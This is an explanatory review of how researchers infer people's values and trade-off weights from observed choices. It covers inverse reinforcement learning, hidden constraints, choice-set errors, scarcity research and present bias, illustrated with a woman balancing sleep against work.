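To infer an agent's weights, the program starts with a guess and uses softmax to predict how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation. It then compares these predictions with the real agent's choices. If it predicts the fast road more often than the real agent takes it, the program lowers the weight on speed. It repeats these steps until the predictions match the real agent's behavior.

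The method makes strong assumptions. The score of a trajectory must be the sum of the scores of its steps, and agents must combine values in a weighted sum with no negative weights. They must also choose rationally according to their values and use other considerations only to break ties. A person who stays up because she cannot face brushing her teeth violates this last assumption.

The team first tested the method in a simulated environment where firefighters in a burning high-rise have seven possible actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment. The firefighters have two values, professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives even at great risk). The team simulated agents with six different sets of weights, and the program recovered every weight to within about 0.002.

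In the second environment, drivers choose routes through part of Shanghai's road network. They care about sustainability (using little fuel), comfort (avoiding fast roads) and efficiency (saving time). The program learned to choose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, but it often got their weights wrong. The table shows four of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of random pairs of trajectories that the program ranked as the driver would.

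| True weights | Inferred weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The driver in the first row does not care about fuel, but the program gave fuel a weight of 0.15. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time often takes the same route as one who wants to save fuel. More observations of the same trips would not fix this, because in this test the program already had the drivers' complete policies rather than a sample of their trips.

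The second paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), looks for groups of agents with similar weights. Its comparisons are simpler, since agents say only which of two trajectories is better or that they are equal. They answer once for each value and once overall. In the initial comparisons, 80 percent of the trajectories come from nearly rational behavior with an occasional random action, and the rest are entirely random.

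A smaller version of the firefighter problem had 15 agents with five different sets of weights. The program found four groups in eight of its ten runs and five in the other two, and it predicted 97 percent of the agents' overall preferences. The other environment had 28 simulated cars with 14 sets of weights on achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. The program found only four to six groups, but still predicted 91 percent of overall preferences.

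It was less accurate at capturing what some values meant. In the car environment, its comfort scores matched the agents' own judgments of which trip was more comfortable on only 75 percent of pairs. That much disagreement makes a weight on "comfort" hard to interpret.

In both tests, the researchers built agents that satisfy their method's assumptions, so the results show that the methods can work when those assumptions hold. In the second paper, the agents' weights came from the part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can reach, so no agent resembled a woman who chooses the (5, 7) schedule. Neither team has yet tried its method on people making chains of choices. Both papers suggest studying non-linear rules and weights that change with context, as when a driver cares more about pollution in crowded neighborhoods.

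### When one value serves another

Fuel and time go together because of the roads, but two values can also go together because a person wants one for the sake of the other. The woman may want sleep partly because it helps her work. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning usually misses such connections. In his example, Miriam gets a flu shot, and a program might infer that she finds the vaccination itself rewarding when she only wants to avoid the flu. The program would then fail to predict that she also values other ways of avoiding it.

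De Font-Reaulx splits the value of an outcome into two parts:

value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things the person values

The second part depends on her beliefs. Suppose a good day at work is worth 10 points to the woman and a bad day is worth nothing. She thinks she has an 80 percent chance of a good day after eight hours of sleep and a 50 percent chance after six. The two extra hours are worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 points because of their effect on work. If she also gets 2 points of enjoyment from the extra sleep itself, it is worth 5 points in total, and she would give up an evening worth 4 points for it.

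A program with separate rewards for sleep and work might attribute all 5 points to sleep. It would then predict that she would make the same choice in a job where alertness hardly matters. But the longer night would be worth only 2 points there, so she would keep her evening. The program would also be wrong if she changed her mind about how much sleep helps her work, even though her values had not changed.

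This is the earlier problem of separating taste from technology, but it can also distort the weight on the other value. Suppose the career scores for the three schedules count only hours worked. Schedule A leaves her so well rested that its true career score is 6 instead of 4, and she knows this. If she chooses A, an observer who uses the score of 4 will conclude that her weight on health is at least 0.57. With the correct score, A is worth 6 + 4w and is her best choice whenever w is at least 0.40. The observer could therefore conclude that she cares more about her health than her career when the opposite is true.

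De Font-Reaulx proposes that programs represent people's beliefs about what leads to what, so that they can predict preferences they have not observed. We can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one, because we know they value their health. In the same way, a program that represented why the woman wanted sleep could predict what she would think of a new shift pattern or a drug that kept her alert. But it would have to learn her beliefs as well as her values.

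### What more choices can add

Well-chosen extra comparisons can narrow a range of weights quickly. Her choice of B, with scores of (7, 8), puts her weight on health between 0.29 and 0.57. We can then ask whether she would take A or C if B were not available. The two are equally good at a weight of 0.43, the midpoint of that range. If she says A, her weight is between 0.43 and 0.57, and we can next ask about schedules scoring (7, 5) and (5, 7), which are equally good at 0.5. Ten perfectly chosen and perfectly answered questions would narrow the original range to a width of less than 0.001.

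*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for any number of values. Its program first finds the best policy for each value alone and asks the user which is best overall. It then uses further comparisons to estimate how much other policies are worth relative to that one. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of values, and each tenfold gain in precision adds about the same number of questions.

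The questions must test different trade-offs. Choosing (5, 8) over (8, 4) means giving up 3 points of health for 4 of career, the same trade-off as between A and B. If the weighted sum is right, we would learn nothing new from her answer.

People also cannot detect very small differences, so Shao and colleagues let them say that two policies seem equally good. Suppose the woman cannot tell schedules apart when their values are within 0.3 points. If she says A and C seem equally good, her weight must be between 0.41 and 0.45. If she says the same about (7, 5) and (5, 7), her weight could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57, because these schedules are so similar. Questions therefore narrow the range more when the two schedules differ greatly in both values.

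Random errors make the process much slower. If her weight is 0.45 and she follows the softmax formula, she will choose A over C only 57 percent of the time. We would need well over a hundred answers to be confident that she prefers A, and by then she may be tired of the questions. Comparisons still have an advantage over numerical ratings, which *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) describes as harder for people to give and less consistent over time.

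Predictions also improved when the program in the second value-system paper regularly asked agents about new trajectories that its own policies had produced. It predicted 97 percent of the firefighters' preferences and 91 percent of the cars', compared with 92 and 77 percent for a version that used only the original comparisons. The policies based on that version's rewards were also very poor, so rewards that fit a fixed set of answers fairly well can still lead to bad decisions.

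Changes in a person's circumstances can replace questions. Suppose the woman's employer offers a fourth schedule that scores 9 for health and 6 for career. If her weights have not changed and she could take the new schedule, staying with B means her weight on health is at most 0.5, and switching means it is at least 0.5.

Kim and colleagues show more generally that each new set of behavior can narrow the range of possible rewards but never widen it, if the limits set for errors are correct. In their setting, several imperfect people pursue the same goal. A new person is certain to narrow the range if they do enough things that nobody in the data had done before and their limit for errors is small enough. Nobody needs to be close to perfect, as long as together they show enough different behavior.

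The most useful changes separate values that usually go together. If driving on some of Shanghai's fast roads began to use more fuel than driving on the slow ones, drivers who wanted to save time would take different routes from drivers who wanted to save fuel. For the woman, a useful change would be a week off work in which family visits kept her as busy as her job does. If she slept less that week, she probably wants sleep partly for her work.

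## Hidden limits and the effects of being short of time

In the example with three schedules, the woman chose B, which scores 7 for health and 8 for career, over A (10 and 4) and C (2 and 10). That put her weight on health between 0.29 and 0.57. The upper bound depends entirely on her choosing B over A. Suppose her employer has put her on an early shift that rules A out, and the observer doesn't know this. Her choice of B then shows only that she prefers it to C, and her weight could be anything from 0.29 to 1.

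Suppose her true weight is 0.8, so she would take A if she could. Under the softmax model, she chooses B on about 97 percent of days, C on the rest, and never A. If a program assumes that all three schedules were open to her, the weight that best fits her behavior is 0.42, about half the true figure. More days of data would not correct this. If the program also has to estimate how consistently she chooses, its estimate of the weight falls further, toward 0.29, because only a very consistent person with a weight near 0.29 would sometimes take C and never take A.

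### Six hours as a rule or as a price

Some limits are rules that people set for themselves. A woman who sleeps six hours may have decided to get at least six, whatever happens, or she may weigh each hour of sleep against her evening and stop at six. A single diary cannot show which she did. The reason involves the Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much better a person could do if one of her limits were slightly looser. The shadow price of time, for example, is the multiplier on the length of the day.

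Three hypothetical women each have 15 hours to divide between sleep (S) and other time (L). For all of them, other time is worth 90 × ln(L) points, so when they have nine hours of it, a little more is worth 10 points an hour.

The first woman has a rule of at least six hours and gets nothing from sleep beyond that. She sleeps exactly six. If she relaxed the rule slightly, she would gain 10 points for each hour she moved to her evening, so the multiplier on her rule is 10. The second woman has no rule, but every hour of sleep is worth 10 points to her. She also sleeps six hours, because that is where an hour of sleep and an hour of her evening are worth the same. Their choices maximize:

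first woman: 90 × ln(L) + 10 × (S − 6)

second woman: 90 × ln(L) + 10 × S

The two lines differ by 60 points no matter how the women divide their time, so both lead to the same choice. The multiplier on the rule has exactly the same effect as a weight on sleep would.

The third woman has a baby who wakes her after six hours. Sleep is worth 12 points an hour to her, and without the baby she would sleep seven and a half hours. An observer who doesn't know about the baby would compare her sleep with her evening and value the sleep at 10 points an hour. The 2-point difference is the multiplier on the limit the baby imposes.

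| | Sleep with 14 hours to divide | With 15 hours | With 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six hours, as a rule | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sleep worth 10 points an hour | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Sleep worth 12 points an hour, baby wakes her after six | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Changing the number of hours distinguishes the second woman from the other two, but it doesn't tell the mother and the woman with the rule apart. A night with the baby at its grandparents' would. So would offering them a reward for sleeping longer, since the woman with the rule would accept for more than 10 points an hour and the mother could not accept however large the reward.

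The overlap between limits and weights is built into maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* shows that the reward weights are Lagrange multipliers, the numbers needed to make the predicted behavior match the observed averages. A hidden limit affects those averages as much as a preference does.

### When the observer gets the options wrong

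*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person could have chosen. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A person's choice set excludes options they don't notice, just as it excludes options their employer forbids.

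They tested this with simulated people who crossed a grid containing patches of lava. Each person picked the best route from a list, and the robot inferred the person's reward function while assuming a different list. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the right list.

| Routes the robot assumed | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
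|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row because most errors did not change what the robot did. Regret can be negative because a false assumption sometimes helps. If the woman's weight on health were 0.4, she would prefer B to A anyway, so an observer who wrongly thought she had turned A down would still correctly conclude that her weight is below 0.57. Assuming too few options has the opposite effect and throws away good evidence. Freedman and colleagues proved that the two errors cancel out on average if they are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either list.

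The woman on the early shift, with a weight of 0.8, belongs in the fourth row because the best schedule was unavailable to her. The error in the last row is much worse. Suppose a nurse on a double shift can sleep either four hours or six, and takes six because she loves sleep. An observer who thinks her options were six, seven or eight hours will conclude that she wants as little sleep as possible. A few severe errors like this account for the high average regret in the experiment, where the worst case had a regret of 24.7.

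The researchers suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming many options, since this makes the outcome in the last row less likely. That is sensible advice for avoiding disasters, but it would not have helped with the early shift. Observers of time use already tend to assume too many options when they treat every hour outside work as free, and so they infer too low a weight for whatever the hidden limit prevents. The experiment also used mostly random lists of routes, while real limits follow patterns. Shift workers, for example, lose the same early-morning hours of sleep every week.

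### Inferring the limits as well as the weights

A program could try to learn the limits from behavior too. If people with very different tastes all avoid the same thing, it may be unavailable to them. The constraint-inference method mentioned above, MOCI, uses this idea. It sorts people into groups with similar weights and lists the situations that nobody was in. It marks one of these as forbidden if doing so makes everyone's observed behavior sufficiently more probable.

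The researchers tested the method on a small grid with simulated travelers. Half preferred walking on grass and half on rocks, and none could enter the water. From ten unlabeled paths of each kind, the program inferred both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares that no traveler had visited. Over 50 runs, it found about 96 percent of the forbidden squares, and about 87 percent of the squares it marked were forbidden. On a five-by-five grid, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same goals.

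Sorting the travelers by taste did little to help find the limits. When the researchers had the program treat them all as one group, it still found about 94 percent of the forbidden squares.

The method also relies on a threshold for how much more probable a limit must make the observed behavior. If the threshold is too low, the program marks squares as forbidden when the travelers merely disliked them. Whether the program infers a rule or a preference therefore depends partly on a number the researcher picks. The researcher also has to specify the number of groups, and the program can only find absolute limits that apply to everyone. It can't represent a speed limit that drivers occasionally break, or a bedtime that a parent usually keeps.

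A program that marks something as forbidden only when nobody in the group does it might work for the staff of one hospital ward, who all have to be up by 5:30 even though they spend their evenings differently. It would not work for a national time-use survey, because somebody in the survey sleeps until nine on a Tuesday. The program could then never mark that as forbidden, even for a woman whose shift starts at six.

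### What happens when limits loosen

Limits on sleep are usually looser at weekends. Hamermesh and Pfann report that adults in the Dutch diaries slept 471 minutes on Fridays and 560 on Sundays. Sunday sleep is not a sure guide to how much people want to sleep, but if a woman also sleeps six hours on Sunday, her job is probably not the reason she is short of sleep.

Long sleep on Sundays is harder to interpret. Suppose she sleeps six hours on five nights and nine on the other two, an average of 6.9. Some of the extra weekend sleep may make up for sleep lost during the week, in which case she would sleep less than nine hours if every night were free. Hamermesh and Pfann remark that people cannot easily substitute one day's sleep for the next day's, which would make weekends a better guide. A long holiday would be a better test, since sleep that only made up for a shortage should shrink after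 the first few nights. Work may not explain all of the low Friday figure either. The diary day ran from midnight to midnight, so an early alarm and a late evening out both reduce Friday's total.

How one person's sleep varies can also reveal a limit. A month of her diaries might show many nights of exactly six hours. If the other nights are all longer, she may have a rule of sleeping at least six hours. If they are all shorter, something is probably waking her. A survey that records one day per person cannot show either pattern.

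In the Dutch diaries, which covered a full week, the sleep of parents with young children varied less around its usual level, a possible sign that they had less choice. But their unusual nights were more likely to come one after another, so a short diary could easily capture an unusual period.

Differences between people are harder to attribute. Averaged over the week, the person at the 10th percentile slept about 7 hours 10 minutes a night and the person at the 90th about 9 hours 25. Needs, tastes and limits could all contribute to that gap.

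The best evidence would come from giving people extra time and watching how they used it. In the Dutch data, an hour less of paid work went with only about seven more minutes of sleep. For someone with average hours, a weighted sum of logarithms with no minimum would predict nearly half an hour. The formula gives seven minutes only if people set aside roughly the first seven hours of sleep and trade only the rest. But people who average more than eight hours may add little sleep because they already get nearly enough, rather than because they protect a minimum. Someone who sleeps six hours might spend more of the extra hour sleeping. The true effect of working an hour less may be even smaller than seven minutes, since people who need little sleep may take on more work.

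Most Europeans get a real 25th hour once a year, when the clocks go back. One week of the 1990 Dutch survey included that Sunday, when the diaries covered 1,500 minutes instead of 1,440. Hamermesh and Pfann excluded the week because they wanted days of equal length. It would be interesting to see how people spent the extra hour, although an hour added in the middle of a Saturday night probably leads to more sleep than one added on a Wednesday afternoon would.

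### Whether scarcity makes people more consistent

All of this assumes that a tighter budget changes only a person's options. *Scarcity Frames Value* (Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan, 2015) argues that it also changes how people judge value. On this account, people often have only a vague idea of what something is worth and take cues from irrelevant details. When they are short of a resource, they think instead about what else they could do with it, which gives them a steadier standard.

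In one experiment, people imagined being on a beach and said how much they would pay for a beer that a friend would fetch from either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store. The beer was the same, and they would drink it on the beach either way. In a large US sample, people with higher incomes offered $6.80 for the hotel's beer and $5.46 for the store's. People with lower incomes offered $6.21 and $5.71, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate study, lower-income people were more likely to say they were thinking about the other things they could not buy.

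In one experiment, 74 people played a trivia game with either 75 or 250 seconds in total. Afterwards, they thought about either their time per round or their time for the whole game, then rated how big a loss ten seconds would feel, from 1 to 11. Players with 250 seconds averaged 8.31 after thinking about a single round and 6.50 after thinking about the whole game. Players with 75 seconds averaged 8.33 and 8.83, which were not reliably different.

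If this is right, diaries from busy people should be better evidence of their values than diaries from people with time to spare. A busy woman deciding whether to watch another episode would think of the sleep she would lose, while someone on holiday might not.

The evidence on the effects of being short of time is weak, however. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity, including the trivia game, with samples two and a half times as large. Only four gave statistically significant results, and three of those were about how money worries affect financial decisions. After fixing an error that the original researchers had pointed out, the team reported a correlation of 0.09 for the trivia game in *Correction for O'Donnell et al.* (2022), compared with about 0.26 in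 the original study. The plausible range was −0.05 to 0.22, so there may be a small effect or none.

The correction also withdrew one of the other replications, because its materials had differed from the original's, and noted that two of the 20 original results had not been significant. The scarcity researchers objected to the whole replication project in a letter, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

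The finding has held up better for money. *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient* (2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Irrelevant details tended to affect people with low incomes less, especially if they were thinking about money worries. But scarcity of money does not remove every inconsistency. In the 2015 research, an arbitrary number mentioned before people named a price swayed lower-income people as easily as others.

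### A difference in options mistaken for a difference in attention

Scarcity research has also had problems with choice sets. In a 2012 paper, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir argued that scarcity makes people concentrate on the shortage and neglect everything else, which they called tunneling. Much of their evidence came from a game in which players fired blueberries at targets. "Poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had 15. The poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot (2.31 versus 1.67). When players could borrow shots at 100 percent interest, poor players borrowed 24 percent of their budget and rich players borrowed 2 percent.

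tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, reanalyzed the data and found a simpler explanation. Targets disappeared once a player hit them, so later shots were worth less. The average shot earned 2.81 points if it was the first on a level and 1.80 if it was the third, and by the 15th it earned only 0.69. Rich players scored less per shot because they took these later shots. In a larger version of the experiment from 2019, rich and poor players did equally well on their first three.

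Players could borrow only when they ran out of shots, which happened on 45 percent of levels for the poor and 2 percent for the rich. Given the chance, the poor borrowed 69 percent of the time, and the few rich players in that position always did. The poor borrowed more in total because they faced the decision far more often, but an observer who looked only at the totals would think they cared less about the downside of borrowing.

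To make the comparison fair, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a new experiment in which rich and poor players had the same number of chances to buy insurance against losing points. Both groups bought about five of the eight policies that were worth the price, but the poor players bought fewer of the two that were not.

A busy woman may cut her sleep short more often than her retired neighbor because she more often reaches eleven o'clock with work unfinished. To compare how they weigh sleep against work, an observer should look only at nights when both had unfinished work.

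### Urgent tasks and valuable ones

Deadlines can distort inferred weights even when people have plenty of time. People often have good reasons to do urgent tasks before important ones. The important task may be harder, the urgent one may pay off sooner or more surely, or a person may plan to do both and start with the one that will expire. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) designed the experiments in *The Mere Urgency Effect* to exclude such reasons, and found that people still tended to choose tasks with short time windows over tasks that paid more.

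According to Government Executive (2018), the short tasks included typing a series of captchas backwards. The precautions included letting people do each task only once and not giving them access to other paid work when they finished. According to Medical Xpress (2018), people attended to the time windows instead of the payoffs, and the effect was stronger among those who felt busy.

This matters for sleep because going to bed rarely has a deadline. Suppose another half-hour of sleep is worth 6 points to the woman and answering a colleague's message is worth 4. The message asks for a reply by midnight, and although nothing would happen if she answered in the morning, the deadline influences her as much as another 3 points would, so she answers it. An observer who doesn't know about this influence will conclude that she values the reply at least as much as the sleep. Because most things that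 compete with sleep have deadlines, repeated choices like this would consistently lead the observer to underestimate the weight she gives sleep.

To test for this, we could remove the deadline and leave everything else the same. If she then goes to bed, the message was not worth the sleep. In ordinary life, though, missing a deadline often has consequences, such as annoying a colleague, and an observer who ignored them would make the opposite mistake.

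### Few hours or little time to decide

Someone who is short of time may have few hours to spend or little time to decide how to spend them, and the two affect inferred weights differently.

Having fewer hours changes what a person chooses even if her weights stay the same. Suppose the woman sets aside five hours for sleep and gives sleep a tenth of whatever remains. With 15 hours a day to divide, she sleeps six, or 40 percent. In a week when overtime leaves her only ten hours a day, she sleeps five and a half, or 55 percent. An observer who uses a logarithmic formula with no minimum will report that her weight on sleep rose from 0.4 to 0.55, while one who includes the five-hour minimum will find a weight of 0.1 in both weeks. The observer can correct for a shortage of hours by using the right options and the right formula.

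Having little time to decide changes how she chooses, even if she has the whole weekend free. If hurry only makes her errors more random, an observer can still infer her trade-offs correctly, as with the careless answers in the choice experiment. It is worse if she takes shortcuts. In the two-job example, her weights gave her a 35 percent chance of choosing the job with more sleep. If she had to answer on the spot and compared only the salaries, the chance would fall to 14 percent, and even an observer who knew exactly which jobs were open to her would conclude that she puts no weight on sleep.

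The scarcity experiments mostly concern the first kind of shortage. In the trivia game, for example, the researchers limited how long people could play but asked about losing ten seconds only after the game was over. The results are therefore weak evidence of what people would have answered in a rush.

In real life, having few free hours and having little time to think often come together, since a woman with a full day also makes more of her decisions between other tasks. We can separate the two by asking her on a quiet Sunday how she wants to divide Tuesday evening. She will still have few free hours on Tuesday, but she will have had time to think about how to use them.

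## Why bias and unusual weights can look the same

At 11 p.m. the woman can go to bed or watch another episode. The episode would give her 5 points of enjoyment now, but she would lose 7 points tomorrow from the missed sleep, so she would be 2 points better off going to bed.

Suppose she has a present bias of 0.6, meaning that she multiplies everything except what happens right now by 0.6. Tomorrow's 7 points then count as 4.2 when she decides, which is less than 5, so she stays up. At noon, the episode and the tiredness would both have been in the future, so she would have counted them as 3 and 4.2 and chosen bed.

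Her sister has no present bias but minds being tired less. For her, a short night takes away 4.2 points and the episode adds 5, so at 11 p.m. she stays up too. An observer who sees only what they do at night cannot tell the sisters apart, however many nights there are. At noon, though, the unbiased sister would still choose the episode, by the same comparison.

Present bias also differs from ordinary impatience. Their neighbor loses 7 points from a short night, but she discounts the future at a steady rate, with anything a day away counting 0.6 times as much. Moving the episode and the tiredness further into the future shrinks both by the same proportion, so she makes the same choice at noon as at night.

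| | At 11 p.m. | At noon beforehand | What she would give up next morning to feel rested at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman: present bias of 0.6, tiredness costs 7 | Stays up | Chooses bed | 7 points |
| Her sister: no bias, tiredness costs 4.2 | Stays up | Chooses the episode | 4.2 points |
| Their neighbor: steady impatience, tiredness costs 7 | Stays up | Chooses the episode | 7 points |

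Impatience as strong as the neighbor's is easy to rule out in most people. Someone that impatient would value something a week away at less than 3 percent of its full worth, and would hardly bother to buy a train ticket in advance.

An observer could measure the woman's bias. Suppose her enjoyment is proportional to the episode's length, with 50 minutes worth 5 points. She would be indifferent between bed and a 42-minute episode if asked at night, and between bed and a 70-minute episode if asked at noon. The ratio of 42 to 70 gives a bias factor of 0.6.

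This works only if the episode and the tiredness are worth the same to her at noon and at night. Suppose an unbiased viewer expects at noon that tonight's second episode will be worth 4 points, but the first ends on a cliffhanger that raises the second's value to 5. If she counts tiredness as a loss of 4.2 points, she will also plan to go to bed and then stay up. Over many evenings, a dull first episode should sometimes send her to bed earlier than planned. If she always revises her plan toward staying up, she is either biased or keeps making the same wrong forecast.

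### Separating goals from planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the problem in its most general form. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They also assume the observer has ideal behavioral evidence, with complete knowledge of the world and of what the person would do in every situation.

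Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the behavior regardless. Even complete knowledge of the woman's behavior would therefore not rule out any goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved a related result. It implies that if someone built a robot to help her, then whatever the robot did, she might have a goal for which its loss was at least half the largest possible loss.

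Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simplicity would help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

- The woman wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behavior.
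- She earns a point whenever she does exactly what she in fact does, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point whenever she does what she in fact does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Running any correct explanation reproduces her behavior, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines of code to that description, so each is close to the minimum length.

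We can't even use simplicity to settle whether she likes sleep. In the explanation where she has a present bias, tiredness takes away 7 points. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, the two reversals cancel out. Her behavior stays the same and the program is only slightly longer, but now she loves being tired and is systematically bad at getting what she wants.

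These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The proofs apply to languages in which steps such as reversing a sign take only a few lines, as they do in ordinary programming languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones because it would have to contain so much. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such bias in every situation. It would also need a standard of rationality, but people from different cultures disagree about that standard, and people sometimes contradict their own earlier answers about it.

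Some people have suggested other measures of simplicity, but counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations, but the researchers expect others to take their place.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example would be that the woman's plan at noon reflects what she wants better than her choice at night does, although that raises the question of which judgment should count for more.

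### What stays unknown if she is rational

The simplest normative assumption is that people make no systematic mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two fields that rely on it. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice use chains of decisions, such as when to replace a car, to estimate what people want. Machine learning researchers do much the same with inverse reinforcement learning. Both fields often arrive at the softmax formula, although economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in people's choices to things that the person can see and the observer can't.

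An observer can't determine what someone wants from behavior alone, even if that person is perfectly rational. Suppose a person faces ten situations with two actions in each. From behavior, the observer can learn at most how often the person takes each action, which comes to ten independent numbers. But the rewards for the actions are 20 unknown numbers, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads are another 200. The observer may also not know how the person discounts the future.

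The sister has no bias. Under softmax, with the episode worth 5 points and tiredness subtracting 4.2, she stays up on 69 percent of nights. We can also explain this behavior by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it. Watching then gets −0.37 points, going to bed gets −1.17, and being tired the next day gets 0. Rawat and Rust point out that this method always fits the observed behavior perfectly, although the rewards are usually wrong.

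The error becomes visible when the consequences change. On a Friday, she can sleep late the next morning, so watching the episode has no downside. Her true rewards imply that she will stay up on 99 percent of such nights. The logarithmic rewards still predict 69 percent, because they leave out her reason for going to bed.

More generally, an observer can shift value between an action and the situation it leads to without changing the predicted behavior, as long as the actions keep leading to the same situations. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic. If those rewards reflect both what drivers want and how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside.

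The usual methods in both fields also assume that people have accurate beliefs about the consequences of their actions. Rawat and Rust think this may often be false, and they note that relatively little work has been done on inferring the goals of people with limited rationality. Allowing for biases adds unknowns to a problem that already has too many.

### Knowing the bias is not enough either

An observer might infer a person's weights more accurately by finding out what bias the person has. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what an observer could learn from someone if the observer already knew how that person discounts the future.

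In their example, a gym membership costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Each comes one step after the last. The person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Before joining, the whole plan is worth:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

That is better than going home, which is worth nothing. Once the person has joined and has to exercise now, the rest of the plan is worth:

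−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is now better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this reversal. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same rewards and discounting, so an observer also has to know how people deal with such reversals. Every form of discounting can produce them except exponential discounting, which reduces value by a fixed proportion at each step.

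Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows all this and has unlimited data cannot generally work out what the person would do without the bias. In nearly every environment where a person's choices affect what happens next, for any true reward function there is another that leads to the same behavior under the person's own discounting, but to different best choices for someone who discounts consistently. This holds as long as the two ways of discounting treat a one-step delay differently.

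In the bedtime choice, for example, the woman prefers the episode at night by 5 − 0.6 × 7, or 0.8 points. Someone with the same bias who values the episode at only 0.8 points and doesn't mind being tired would also prefer it by 0.8 points, so she would stay up just as often. Yet without the bias, the woman should go to bed and the other person should watch the episode.

Even the woman's choice at noon can't distinguish her from the other person, who could make the same choice. Suppose they could both commit at noon to going to bed, and both know they will otherwise stay up. The woman would gain 1.2 points from committing, which is 0.6 times the 2 points she would save. The other person would lose 0.48 points, but would also gain 1.2 overall if she got 1.68 points of satisfaction from making a sensible plan. We reject this far-fetched explanation because of what we assume people enjoy, not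 because of anything either person did.

The theorem shows that a misleading alternative exists, but not that it is plausible. It also applies only to tasks that end after a limited number of steps, and only to behavior in a single environment. An observer who also saw what the same person did when short nights had different consequences could rule out many of the alternatives.

### When people misread the results of their choices

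Present bias affects how much a consequence counts, but people can also be wrong about what the consequences were. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose the woman has a good day after 40 percent of late nights and 60 percent of early ones. She remembers every good day correctly but remembers a quarter of her bad days as good. To her, late nights seem to lead to good days 55 percent of the time (40 percent plus a quarter of 60), and early nights 70 percent. Another woman has an accurate memory, and her true chances are 55 and 70 percent. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both women start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, any given sequence of choices is as likely from one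 as from the other. No analysis of their choices could therefore identify the biased woman more reliably than guessing. In simulations, the classifiers the researchers tried were right about 50 percent of the time.

The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know the true chances. An observer who knew that late nights worked out only 40 percent of the time could tell the two women apart. In the simulations, an observer who saw the results did learn which user was biased.

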